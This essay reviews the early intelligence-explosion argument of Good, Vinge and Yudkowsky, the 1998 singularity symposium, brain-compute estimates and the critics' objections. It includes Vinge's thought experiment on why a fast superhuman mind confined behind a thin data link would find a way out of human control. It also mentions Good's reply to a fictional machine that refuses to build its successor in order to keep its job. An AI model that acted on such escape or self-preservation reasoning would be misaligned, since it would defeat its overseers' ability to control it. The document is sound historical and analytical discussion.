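# Can designed minds lead to intelligence far beyond the human level? The early singularity argument and its critics

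## What did the early singularity writers claim?

A small number of mathematicians, programmers and philosophers developed the early singularity argument between the 1960s and the late 1990s. The argument is roughly that if people can design a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine should be better than they are at designing machines, so it could design a better one still. After enough rounds, the machines would be far more intelligent than people. The British statistician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, began to speak of a coming "singularity" in the 1980s and set out his ideas in a 1993 essay. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a written symposium on Vinge's idea, in which supporters and doubters had to answer one another.

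The original argument is about mind design, which means building an intelligent system from an engineered or trained architecture. The same writers also discussed copying a particular brain and enhancing a living one. These are different projects, but the writers did not always distinguish them from mind design.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Alan Turing, Good's wartime colleague at Bletchley Park, also expected machines to overtake people. He wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this remark in a timeline of such ideas. Good contributed a particular mechanism, which Muehlhauser dates to a 1959 paper.

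In an early version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby could probably be built for many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before it. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling below the level of gifted people, but if it did, explosive progress would have to come from specially bred humans.

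In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) applied the idea of an explosion to intelligence itself rather than to science. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Decades later, in *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers still presented this passage as the basic argument.

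A machine that meets the definition already far surpasses every person at everything before the explosion begins. The famous passage therefore doesn't cover the step from a machine of ordinary human ability to an ultraintelligent one, which Good addressed with a guess about price. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical on its own, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He gave no calculation for this figure, which is much less optimistic than the small percentage of 1962.

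Good also responded to an objection from a science-fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. So the 1965 paper already includes both a machine that designs its successor and a machine that alters itself, two processes that later writers would separate.

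In the paper's best-known line, Good claims that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition applies to the claim about the last invention but not to the intelligence explosion, since a machine that was not docile could design better machines just as well. Good mentions docility only in this clause, though he was plainly aware of its importance. To estimate the machine's value, he took another writer's estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world and suggested a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. Yet he opens the paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

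Most of the monograph is about the brain. Good held that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he spent many pages on a theory meant to provide some of that understanding. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to an assembly of nerve cells that fire together. Good modified this idea by dividing each assembly into subassemblies, which different assemblies can share. In his theory, the meaning of a recalled statement is physically the set of subassemblies it leaves active. These subassemblies make some thoughts more likely than others to come next.

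Good thought the designers would need less understanding than that programme suggests. He expected the first machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, with millions of units working in parallel. If the designers chose its parameters correctly and connected it properly to its senses and its means of action, the network would "largely take care of" the problem of meaning. It would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does, so its teachers would not need a finished theory of semantics. The designers would find the right parameters, and even the right design philosophy, by successive approximation. This matters when judging whether people can design a mind, because a designer in Good's sense may set up and train something he only partly understands. Good acknowledged that all this was speculative. He promised no blueprint and described his conclusions as primarily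 his own opinions.

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge wrote nearly thirty years later, for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that technology would soon create entities of greater than human intelligence, and he listed four ways in which it might do so:

- Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent.
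- Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge added in notes to a later copy of his essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that the fourth does too, indirectly. Only the first is mind design in the strict sense. Vinge thought that having several routes was a reason for confidence, since one could fail without ruling out the others. He also thought that intelligence amplification, his name for improving people through their tools and networks, was probably the easier route.

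Vinge's reasoning about what happens next starts from speed, whereas Good's starts from skill at design. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, and natural selection has to try things out in the world itself. People can run "what-ifs" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a comparable gap between themselves and people. Progress would then quicken, and Vinge saw "no reason" why it should not include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He argues by analogy and then challenges the reader to find an obstacle, without modeling how hard each successive improvement would be. He discusses even the step from a machine equal to people to one above them only in a parenthesis, where he says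 that if the first is possible there is "little doubt" that the second will come shortly afterwards.

Vinge quoted Good's passage and credited him with capturing the essence of the runaway, but complained that he had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He therefore did not believe that Good's condition that the machine be docile could be met.

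To argue that a superhuman machine could not be kept confined, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their house, with only a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. In the time you did a year's thinking, your masters would do about half a minute's, and within a few years of your own time you would surely find a way out. Vinge called a mind like ours that runs faster "weak superhumanity." Strong superhumanity would differ from the human mind in kind. He admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he suggested imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed and asking whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight.

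The dog example shows fairly convincingly that speeding up a mind does not turn it into a different kind of mind. It does not show that any kind of mind is as far above the human mind as the human mind is above a dog's. Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence assumed only the weak form, a faster mind, and that the strong form, a qualitatively better one, was the better guide to the future. Readers of the early texts have to check which form an author means, because the arguments for the two are different, and evidence for the weak form is only indirect evidence for the strong form.

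### The extropian list and Yudkowsky's pages

During the 1990s, much of the discussion took place on the extropian mailing list. The extropians were transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom joined the transhumanists in those years, and a New Yorker profile of him, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, calls the movement "fractious" and "quasi-utopian". Its members included programmers, academics and enthusiasts.

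Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenage programmer, announced two web pages there on 18 November 1996. In the announcement, *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) said that the first page, *Staring Into the Singularity*, was meant to impress on readers how incomprehensible minds above the human level would be, and that it told them to get to the singularity as fast as possible. The second defended what he called Algernon's Law, that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. In 1998 he posted a series on how an AI of human ability might become something greater. He later rejected this early work, but it introduced an idea into the debate that neither Good nor Vinge had spelled out, that improvement could feed back into the power to improve.

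*Staring Into the Singularity* puts the idea in numbers. Researchers have been doubling the speed of computers every two years or so. Suppose computers of human ability take over the research and spend two years on the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling, which also takes two years' worth of work, in one calendar year, the one after that in six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years, and within that time the computers' speed would pass every finite bound.

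Hanson quoted this passage during the 1998 debate as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. In his reply (in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Yudkowsky said that he had written the passage to illustrate positive feedback and that it was not plausible as an actual scenario, because nothing justified the assumption that the doublings would continue forever with the same effort for each. He did defend the general point that once technology can enhance intelligence, the rate of technical progress depends on how far progress has already gone.

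### The 1998 symposium

Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, thought that people had talked a great deal about the singularity but examined it very little, because their conversations kept changing topic. He therefore organized a discussion focused on Vinge's views. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) told the extropian list that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's writings, and that 13 had responded. Vinge would answer them, and then anyone could join in.

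*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) lists 34 people invited to comment, including Good, the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler. Those who wrote comments included Bostrom, Hanson, the science-fiction writer David Brin and the extropian philosopher Max More. The open debate ran on the mailing list from 6 to 20 September. Because 21 of the 34 did not comment, the symposium cannot serve as a survey of informed opinion in 1998. It is valuable for its objections, several of which economists and philosophers later rediscovered and put into equations.

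By the end of the first week, most participants were debating their own versions of the idea, so the discussion did little to pin down the claim. In a thread on the step from human-level AI to something greater, Yudkowsky argued that someone would have to flesh out Vinge's statements with a specific model whose assumptions others could challenge. Hanson (1998) replied on 11 September that he wanted Vinge to supply the model. Yudkowsky (1998) answered within the hour that Vinge was busy and that an analysis by one of Vinge's supporters should also count.

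On 16 September, Vinge reduced his position to two points in *Singularity: Vinge responds*. He wrote that superhuman intelligence was a plausible eventuality if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than past advances. Neither point concerns how fast events would move. Hanson's reply, also among the posts in Finney and colleagues, begins "O.K. Uncle". He wrote that, as far as he could now tell, the singularity meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed, he added, were not part of the concept, and Vinge would not defend them.

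Hanson was a little hard on Vinge, who had never offered the essay as a model and who in the same post ranked the scenarios he thought most likely. But the complaint is fair in one respect, because no single text by Good, Vinge or Yudkowsky sets out the whole argument and its premises. Anyone who wants to test the argument has to assemble it first.

### Three senses of "singularity"

Part of the trouble was the word "singularity", which Vinge used for a point where "our old models must be discarded". He cited an earlier use by the mathematician John von Neumann. Stanislaw Ulam reported in the 1950s that von Neumann had spoken of ever-accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

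Bostrom, in his comment for the symposium, distinguished three meanings of "singularity". Verticality is a time at which technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of minds well above the human level. Unpredictability is a point beyond which nobody can foresee anything of substance. Vinge appeared to believe in all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, we should say that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. He called the question purely verbal, but people who answer it differently talk past one another. Sixteen years later, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom still complained that writers used the word "confusedly in many disparate senses".

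Good's reasoning applies to the second sense and to the part of the first that concerns how quickly one machine leads to a better one. It doesn't apply directly to the rest of Verticality. Bostrom thought, for instance, that advanced nanotechnology, the building of objects molecule by molecule, would make progress very fast by the standards of the day even without superintelligence. In his replies to the commentators, Vinge called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence, and he inferred this effect mostly by analogy with past progress.

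The claim that the future will be unpredictable can be set aside. Bostrom regarded it as a very strong claim and a "mental block", since someone who really accepted it would have no reason to try to make the outcome a good one. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, added that butterflies avoid people without understanding them at all, so even a very large gap in intelligence leaves some room for prediction. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still be predictable in some of the ways that matter. The future could also be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to machines.

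### The argument as a chain

The remaining claim is about minds and has five parts. The second depends on the first, and the third on the second. The last two, about how far and how fast intelligence increases, both depend on the third but not on each other. A series of machines might far surpass the human level over several centuries, or improve quickly for a year and stop a little above it. Definitions can obscure this distinction. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers defined a singularity as a "rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", which combines distance and speed.

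1. People can design a mind. Some engineered or trained system reaches the general range of human ability. Good expected this to take a better understanding of the brain and a large network that learns the rest.

2. A designed mind can exceed ours. The methods that produce a machine equal to people, or some affordable extension of them, also produce one above the best people. Good's evidence was his guess about double the cost. More parted company with the argument at this link: he had no doubt that human-level AI would come at some point, and a good deal of doubt that anything drastically more intelligent would follow at once.

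3. Such a mind can design a better one. Good treated this as a consequence of his definition, although the definition compares the machine with people as a designer, and the argument needs it to improve on itself.

4. The chain goes far. The third link holds again for each new machine, enough times to end well above the human level, and no ceiling of the kind Good considered in 1962 stops it early. For Vinge the end point would be strong superhumanity, beyond anything that a faster human mind could reach.

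5. The chain goes fast. Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff from a soft one, and in later usage a hard takeoff runs from the human level to far beyond it in hours to months, while a soft one takes years or decades. In September 1998 he rated a very hard takeoff the likeliest outcome. This was the link that Hanson attacked most persistently. In a post called *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* he observed that most people would grant such a transformation over a billion years, and that what set Vinge apart was the belief that it would probably take just a few.

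## Why might a designed mind be more intelligent than any person?

Max More doubted the second link in the argument, that a designed mind can exceed ours, and his doubt prompted the most detailed early defence of it. In *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) credited More with the challenge that made him write down everything that would affect a self-improving program's progress. One part of that work covered "The AI Advantage", his name for what a mind gains by running on a computer. In a companion piece, *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that a program with every human ability would already be well past the human level, because it would also have the advantages of a computer.

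The answer depends on what "human-equivalent" means, as Yudkowsky noticed. If engineers reproduce all of human thought and add speed and memory, the machine will be more capable than a person. But if they reproduce only part of human thought, speed and memory might just make up the difference, so that the system performs about as well as a person overall. Yudkowsky thought such a program might stay at that level for years. He guessed ten at most, without a calculation.

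### The advantages one at a time

The simplest advantage of a designed mind is speed. Yudkowsky assumed that neurons fire at about 200 hertz. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the processors of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, run at 1.55 gigahertz, which is nearly eight million times as fast. A computer would not necessarily think eight million times faster than a person, because the brain's hundred billion neurons all work at once and a processor may need many cycles to do what one neuron does in an instant. The advantage is greatest when each step depends on the result of the one before. In a tenth of a second, a chain of neurons firing at 200 hertz completes about 20 steps, while a processor at 1.55 gigahertz completes 155 million.

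Running a human-level mind faster would produce what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Bostrom (1998) pointed out in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that this would require no further progress in software. Once an AI of human ability exists, its owners can move it to a computer twice as fast, where the same mind will think twice as fast, and they can do this again with each new generation of hardware.

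A designed mind can also have more hardware than fits in a skull. Yudkowsky argued that evolution stopped enlarging the human brain when the extra food a larger brain needed outweighed the benefit. Data centers have limits too, but much higher ones. The largest one in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, draws about 1,037 megawatts, some fifty million times the roughly 20 watts a brain uses.

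The effect of the extra hardware is less certain. Yudkowsky claimed that giving more neurons to a mental ability makes it faster, widens its searches and, most importantly, gives it a finer grain, so that the mind notices the parts of a thing where another mind sees only the whole. He imagined six billion people who know a trillion words between them, and a machine that has heard only a hundred words but has formed the concept of a letter. The machine would understand something about words that all those people had missed. This illustrates well how a mind could be better in kind, but his evidence that extra neurons have this effect was partly personal observation, which he admitted was difficult to prove. Size alone is clearly not enough. Bostrom noted that whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than people but lack human language and abstract understanding.

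Exact memory is a more modest advantage. People working through a long argument lose track of intermediate results, and More counted this among the limits that a sped-up human mind would keep. A computer can store every step and read it back unchanged. Capacity is not an obstacle. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Lux, a new American machine, has about eleven times as much fast memory, going by the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). However, a neural network spreads what it has learned over its connection strengths, and it can misremember much as people do. It has exact memory only for the records it keeps separately, and it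 has to be good at consulting them.

Copying may matter more than any of these. Every animal has to learn for itself, but people can copy a trained program. Moravec observed that the speech-recognition software of his day took months or years to train, but every customer's copy was "born" fully educated. Copying saves the computation that repeating the training would take. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the example of an image classifier whose training took about a billion times as much computation as classifying one picture. A thousand copies of a great physicist would need only one education. Bostrom suggested that if AIs had standardized modules, engineers might also copy a single skill from one AI into another, so that the achievements of different machines would add up in a way that people's do not. Copying a whole mind doesn't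 require such modules, but it yields more minds of the same quality, and whether many of them amount to something superhuman depends on how well they can divide up the work.

A program might also be able to read and alter its own code, while people cannot inspect or rewire their own neurons. Whether this would allow a mind to redesign its own architecture is a much larger question, but it is fairly clear that a program could experiment on itself more safely than a person could. Yudkowsky thought that if he could reprogram his own brain, he would probably cripple himself by accident. A program could try each change on a copy and go back to the old version if it failed.

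### Kasparov with Deep Blue's search, and a sense for code

In 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined vast numbers of positions and judged each rather crudely, while Kasparov examined few and judged them very well. Yudkowsky asked what a mind with both abilities would be like.

In the loose form of the combination, Kasparov wonders how he might get a queen to a certain square, and an automatic search goes through a million moves and gives him the answer in a fraction of a second. He uses the search like a calculator, but without having to type. In the closer form, the search is part of his perception. When he looks at a position, he sees the result of searching a million continuations, and he consciously chooses among the dozen most likely positions five moves ahead, rather than among individual moves as an ordinary player does.

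Yudkowsky's other example is a new sense. People can rotate an object in their minds without knowing any geometry because they have a visual cortex, a brain region that processes shapes. They have no such region for computer programs, so they have to reason about code step by step, which Yudkowsky compared to learning geometry without a visual cortex. He proposed giving an AI a "codic cortex", a module that does for code what the visual cortex does for shapes. Such an AI would directly perceive what code does, both while writing it and while it runs. It would notice mistakes as easily as we notice a crooked line, and it would not need the programming languages that people invented to make code readable.

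Both examples describe a benefit without explaining how to build what would provide it. The chess example is stronger, because both halves of the combination existed in 1998 and only needed to be joined. The codic cortex example relies on an analogy between code and space, which may not hold. The visual system can exploit regularities in space, such as how a small movement changes the view only slightly, but changing one character of a program can change everything it does.

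### How much computing is a brain worth?

Moravec and Bostrom each estimated how fast a computer would need to be to do what the brain does, so that they could predict when machines might have the raw computing power for human intelligence.

Moravec began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did something similar. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, each signaling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. A vision program needed around 100 instructions for each detection. Multiplying 1,000,000 by 10 and 100 gives 10⁹ instructions per second for the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

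Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing speed. He estimated that Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at about a thirtieth of that speed, and Deep Blue and Kasparov were close to equal at chess. These figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to the game. Moravec found this plausible, but he had no independent measurement of the fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

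Bostrom instead counted signals. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5 × 10³ synapses per neuron, 10² signals per second per synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. He regarded this as close to an upper bound, because large groups of neurons often fire together so that their signal can be detected above the noise. He used Moravec's figure as the lower bound. Moravec assumed efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons, while Bostrom assumed that the computer simulates every neuron.

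Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether computing power was what limited AI, but did not dispute Moravec's estimate. In the same exchange Anders Sandberg, a fellow contributor to the Vinge symposium, challenged the estimate. He doubted that the retina was typical of the brain, since it is flat and highly specialized. He also objected to scaling by volume, because the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure was too small, although scaling by neurons would imply it was too large. He separately calculated a figure of 10¹⁶ operations per second from signals between groups of about 100 neurons in the cortex. Moravec replied that the number of signals is a poor measure of how much useful computation they add up to.

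More than twenty years later Carlsmith consulted over 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina than to modeling the brain's mechanisms, and judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, given the right software. The estimates of 1998 have held up reasonably well, in the sense that the figure from a careful later review falls between them.

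Computers have since exceeded all of these figures. The supercomputer LineShine performs 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test, according to the TOP500 ranking (2026).

| Estimate | Starting point | Operations per second | LineShine's speed as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | 22,000 |
| Carlsmith | Several methods and expert opinion | 10¹⁵ | 2,200 |
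| Sandberg | Signals between groups of cortical neurons | 10¹⁶ | 220 |
| Bostrom | Signals at every synapse | 10¹⁷ | 22 |

The multiples are rough, because the estimates count different kinds of operation and the supercomputer test uses high-precision arithmetic. AI programs can use less precise arithmetic. Each AI chip on Lux performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, which is about fifty times Moravec's estimate for a brain.

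Bostrom's dates were good too. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by October 2005, and Japan's Fugaku had passed the upper one by 2020. Yet in the postscript where he recorded Blue Gene/L's speed, Bostrom wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This fits Moravec's view that nobody would spend a machine worth tens of millions of dollars on imitating one person, and that AI would have to wait until that much computing power cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. By Carlsmith's figures, a chip with that power cost about $10,000 in 2020.

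### The space of possible minds

All of these advantages start from the human mind and add something to it. A more general argument holds that the human mind is only one design among many. In a 1984 paper, the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed studying the structure of the whole space of possible minds, which he thought would have many divisions, instead of looking for a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. Yudkowsky later argued that because human brains share the same basic design, human minds occupy a small region of this space, and a designed mind could lie far outside it.

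The best possible mind is very unlikely to be near the human level. Evolution built the brain from slow cells, on a limited supply of food, by modifying the brains of earlier animals, and it selected for reproductive success rather than intelligence. Removing any of these constraints would probably make better designs possible.

Yudkowsky conceded, however, that the roughly similar intelligence of all people might mark a barrier that any mind would run into. He answered that genes and a process of growth, rather than people themselves, wire human brains, so the human level may only be the limit of that process. This weakens the case for a universal barrier without ruling one out.

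Even if better minds are possible, people may not be able to find them. Most arrangements of computer code do nothing useful, and excellent designs can be numerous yet still make up a tiny fraction of all possible designs. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec argued that the search must be manageable because evolution found human intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures. But this is evidence about finding only one kind of mind. It doesn't show how many more trials it would take to find a much better one, or whether a search that starts from human ideas would ever come near it.

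### Fast dogs and fast insects

More used Vinge's example of a sped-up dog as an objection. He granted that engineers could speed up an AI of human ability, but argued that it might never become more than a very fast human mind, just as a very fast dog still cannot play chess. He thought faster thinking would make no major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

Alexander Chislenko, another of the symposium's commentators, applied the same reasoning to hardware. If programmers can already imitate a small insect, and in forty years they have a million times the memory and speed, he wrote, they will have "a lot of very fast insects". To get anything better they would need better design methods, which either slow human beings would have to invent or some automatic process would have to evolve.

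Chess shows where More's objection applies. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, traced the rise of chess programs from hopeless beginners in 1956 to the level of the world champion in 1997. He credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. Speed turned a bad player into a great one because the program already had the rules and a way of telling good positions from bad. A dog has neither, so speed doesn't help it. How much a mind gains from speed therefore depends on whether it can already represent the problem and recognize a better answer. People can do this for a very wide range of problems, which makes a fast person a more promising case than a fast dog. But there may be problems that people can't represent at all, and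 More's objection still applies to those.

Chislenko's version is harder to answer, since it concerns where the design comes from. Moravec's history of robotics contains a partial answer. At a million instructions per second, a vision program could follow a white line, and the best programs were carefully written by hand. At a hundred million, it could follow a road, and by then the programs had so many adjustable settings that automatic learning set them better than programmers could. Besides running the old programs faster, the extra hardware made it practical to design programs by having the machine learn from examples what nobody knew how to write down.

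Hanson suspected that Moravec had chosen favorable cases. Many AI researchers avoided vision and speech because those fields needed so much computing power, and worked instead on problems where they thought the main thing lacking was knowledge. More hardware might do little for those problems. Some researchers had also long believed that hardware was never the obstacle. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were sufficient and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

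Moravec conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, other shortages would become important. Events after 2005 support Chislenko on this point, because brain-sized hardware did not produce a brain-like mind by itself. But he seems to have been too pessimistic in supposing that better designs must come from either slow people or slow evolution. Training a large network is a third way, and it turns computing power into software that, as Carlsmith puts it, "you wouldn't otherwise know how to make".

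### Which advantages have appeared so far?

Speed, size and copying are no longer speculative. Companies train a model once and run many copies of it at once, much as Moravec described. They also operate at a scale far beyond a single supercomputer. According to an Epoch AI count quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the two largest AI data centers together have the computing power of about 2.1 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip.

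The combination that Yudkowsky imagined for Kasparov exists in some games. AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, uses a trained network to judge positions and to guide a search through possible moves. It plays better than any person. It learned by playing about five million games against itself, and a person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need more than 500 years to play that many. There are now similar cases in parts of mathematics. In May 2025, DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the well-known 1969 method.

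The advantages that would make a mind qualitatively better are much harder to identify in existing systems. Language models write code fluently, but they read it as text, and it is unclear whether any of them perceives what a program does the way people perceive a shape. The clearest superhuman results also come from problems where a computer can check the answer, so a system can make millions of attempts and keep the ones that work. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills, for which there is no automatic check.

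## Does "far beyond human intelligence" mean anything definite?

The fourth step in the argument is that the chain of machines ends well above the human level, so the argument needs to explain what "well above" means. Vinge relied on comparisons with animals, and his favorite was a goldfish. More quotes his explanation in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge thought that if you brought Mark Twain to 1997 in a time machine, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and he would love it. If you tried the same with a goldfish, it would stay "permanently clueless". Vinge expected people to be in the goldfish's position once superhuman minds existed.

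The comparison combines the claim that superhuman minds will do things people can't with the claim that people won't understand those minds or what they do, however patiently someone explains. Most of the objections in 1998 were to the second claim.

### What a goldfish lacks

Hanson argued that whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another should depend on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds, not on how far the other exceeds it in intelligence. A goldfish fails to understand us because it apparently can't understand anything abstract. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish systems that can express almost any claim from systems that can express only a few kinds, and people, unlike goldfish, belong to the first group. Hanson added that even very stupid computer programs can "understand" nearly anything if someone explains it in enough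 detail.

That last remark uses the word very loosely, since a program can follow instructions without grasping what they are for. But Hanson's main point is strong. The step from goldfish to human includes gaining general language, and nobody has shown that a second step of that sort exists.

Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made the argument more formal. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and people with pencil and paper seem able to act as one. Sullivan imagined all truths as a square, with human knowledge as a branching tree inside it. A superhuman mind might be born with the whole tree obvious to it and would extend the branches faster than we do, but it would still be exploring truths inside the square, which a broad-minded person could also learn, "given time and data". He compared this difference to the one between a computer with 16 megabytes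 of memory and one with 4 kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no reason to believe that such a difference exists above the human level.

He also found an inconsistency in the position of Yudkowsky and others who expected AI to produce such minds. They used the theory of universal computation to argue that a machine could do whatever a brain does, but then supposed that the resulting mind would do something no universal computer can.

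If minds are computations, Sullivan's argument rules out minds that are incomprehensible in principle, but very little follows from it about what happens in practice. Carlsmith's figure for a brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person working through those operations by hand, at one a second, would need more than 30 million years to reproduce a single second of thought, and might do every step correctly without understanding what the whole was about. Sullivan's own example has the same difficulty. Sixteen megabytes is about four thousand times 4 kilobytes, and many programs that run on the larger machine won't run on the smaller one at all. He allowed for this by accepting that there could be ideas too big for a human memory to hold.

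Finney gave the example of butterflies, which avoid people without understanding them, and asked about prediction rather than understanding. Evolution has given insects a model of the world that covers food, danger and the need for rest. He thought the fair test was whether that model works when people are part of the world, and it works tolerably well. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches have thrived alongside people while predicting only the few things about human life that affect them. This is modest comfort for people facing superhuman minds, because the insects' success depends on how little they need to know.

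### How far Vinge gave way

In his reply to the commentators, Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He defended only the milder claim that progress would become harder to understand. He said his intuition still favored the strong version, but that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed" view increasingly plausible.

He even sketched a superhuman mind that people could imagine fairly well. Most of what goes on in a human head is unconscious, and the part that is self-aware is probably small. A superhuman mind might have a conscious part no deeper than ours but base its decisions on a vastly larger unconscious organization. From outside, it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

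Hanson wrote on 7 September 1998 that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, although Vinge still liked the word. But in one of the last posts in Finney and colleagues, Vinge told the list that the change would very likely be as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, "(or a goldfish :-)". He held the same view in a 2008 interview, published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), where he said that a goldfish could not understand the conversation he and the interviewer were having, and that he believed more strongly than most people in a limit to what we can foresee. He granted that the point might be moot if people became more intelligent along the way. Moravec had made the same point to him in 1982, saying that he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to find it quite clear.

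An example from Yudkowsky makes the milder claim more exact. It comes from *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to found. Suppose you showed someone in 1517 the design for an air conditioner. They couldn't tell that it would be a good way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. If you taught them the physics, they could follow the design. So a more capable mind may have plans that we can't recognize as plans until they work, even though we could understand an explanation afterwards. This gives "less understandable" a definite sense that Hanson could accept. But the example shows a gap in knowledge, since people in 1517 had the same brains as we do. Yudkowsky's claim that a similar and much larger gap separates people from chimpanzees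 is plausible, but it again relies on a comparison with animals.

### Kelly's objection to the ladder

All of these comparisons place goldfish, chimpanzees, people and machines on one line. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his site The Technium in 2017, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that there is no such line. If intelligence were a single quantity, he wrote, we should be able to rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, but nobody can. He gave the example of a squirrel, which remembers for years where it hid several thousand acorns, something no person could do. Kelly argued that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities that differs from species to species, and concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

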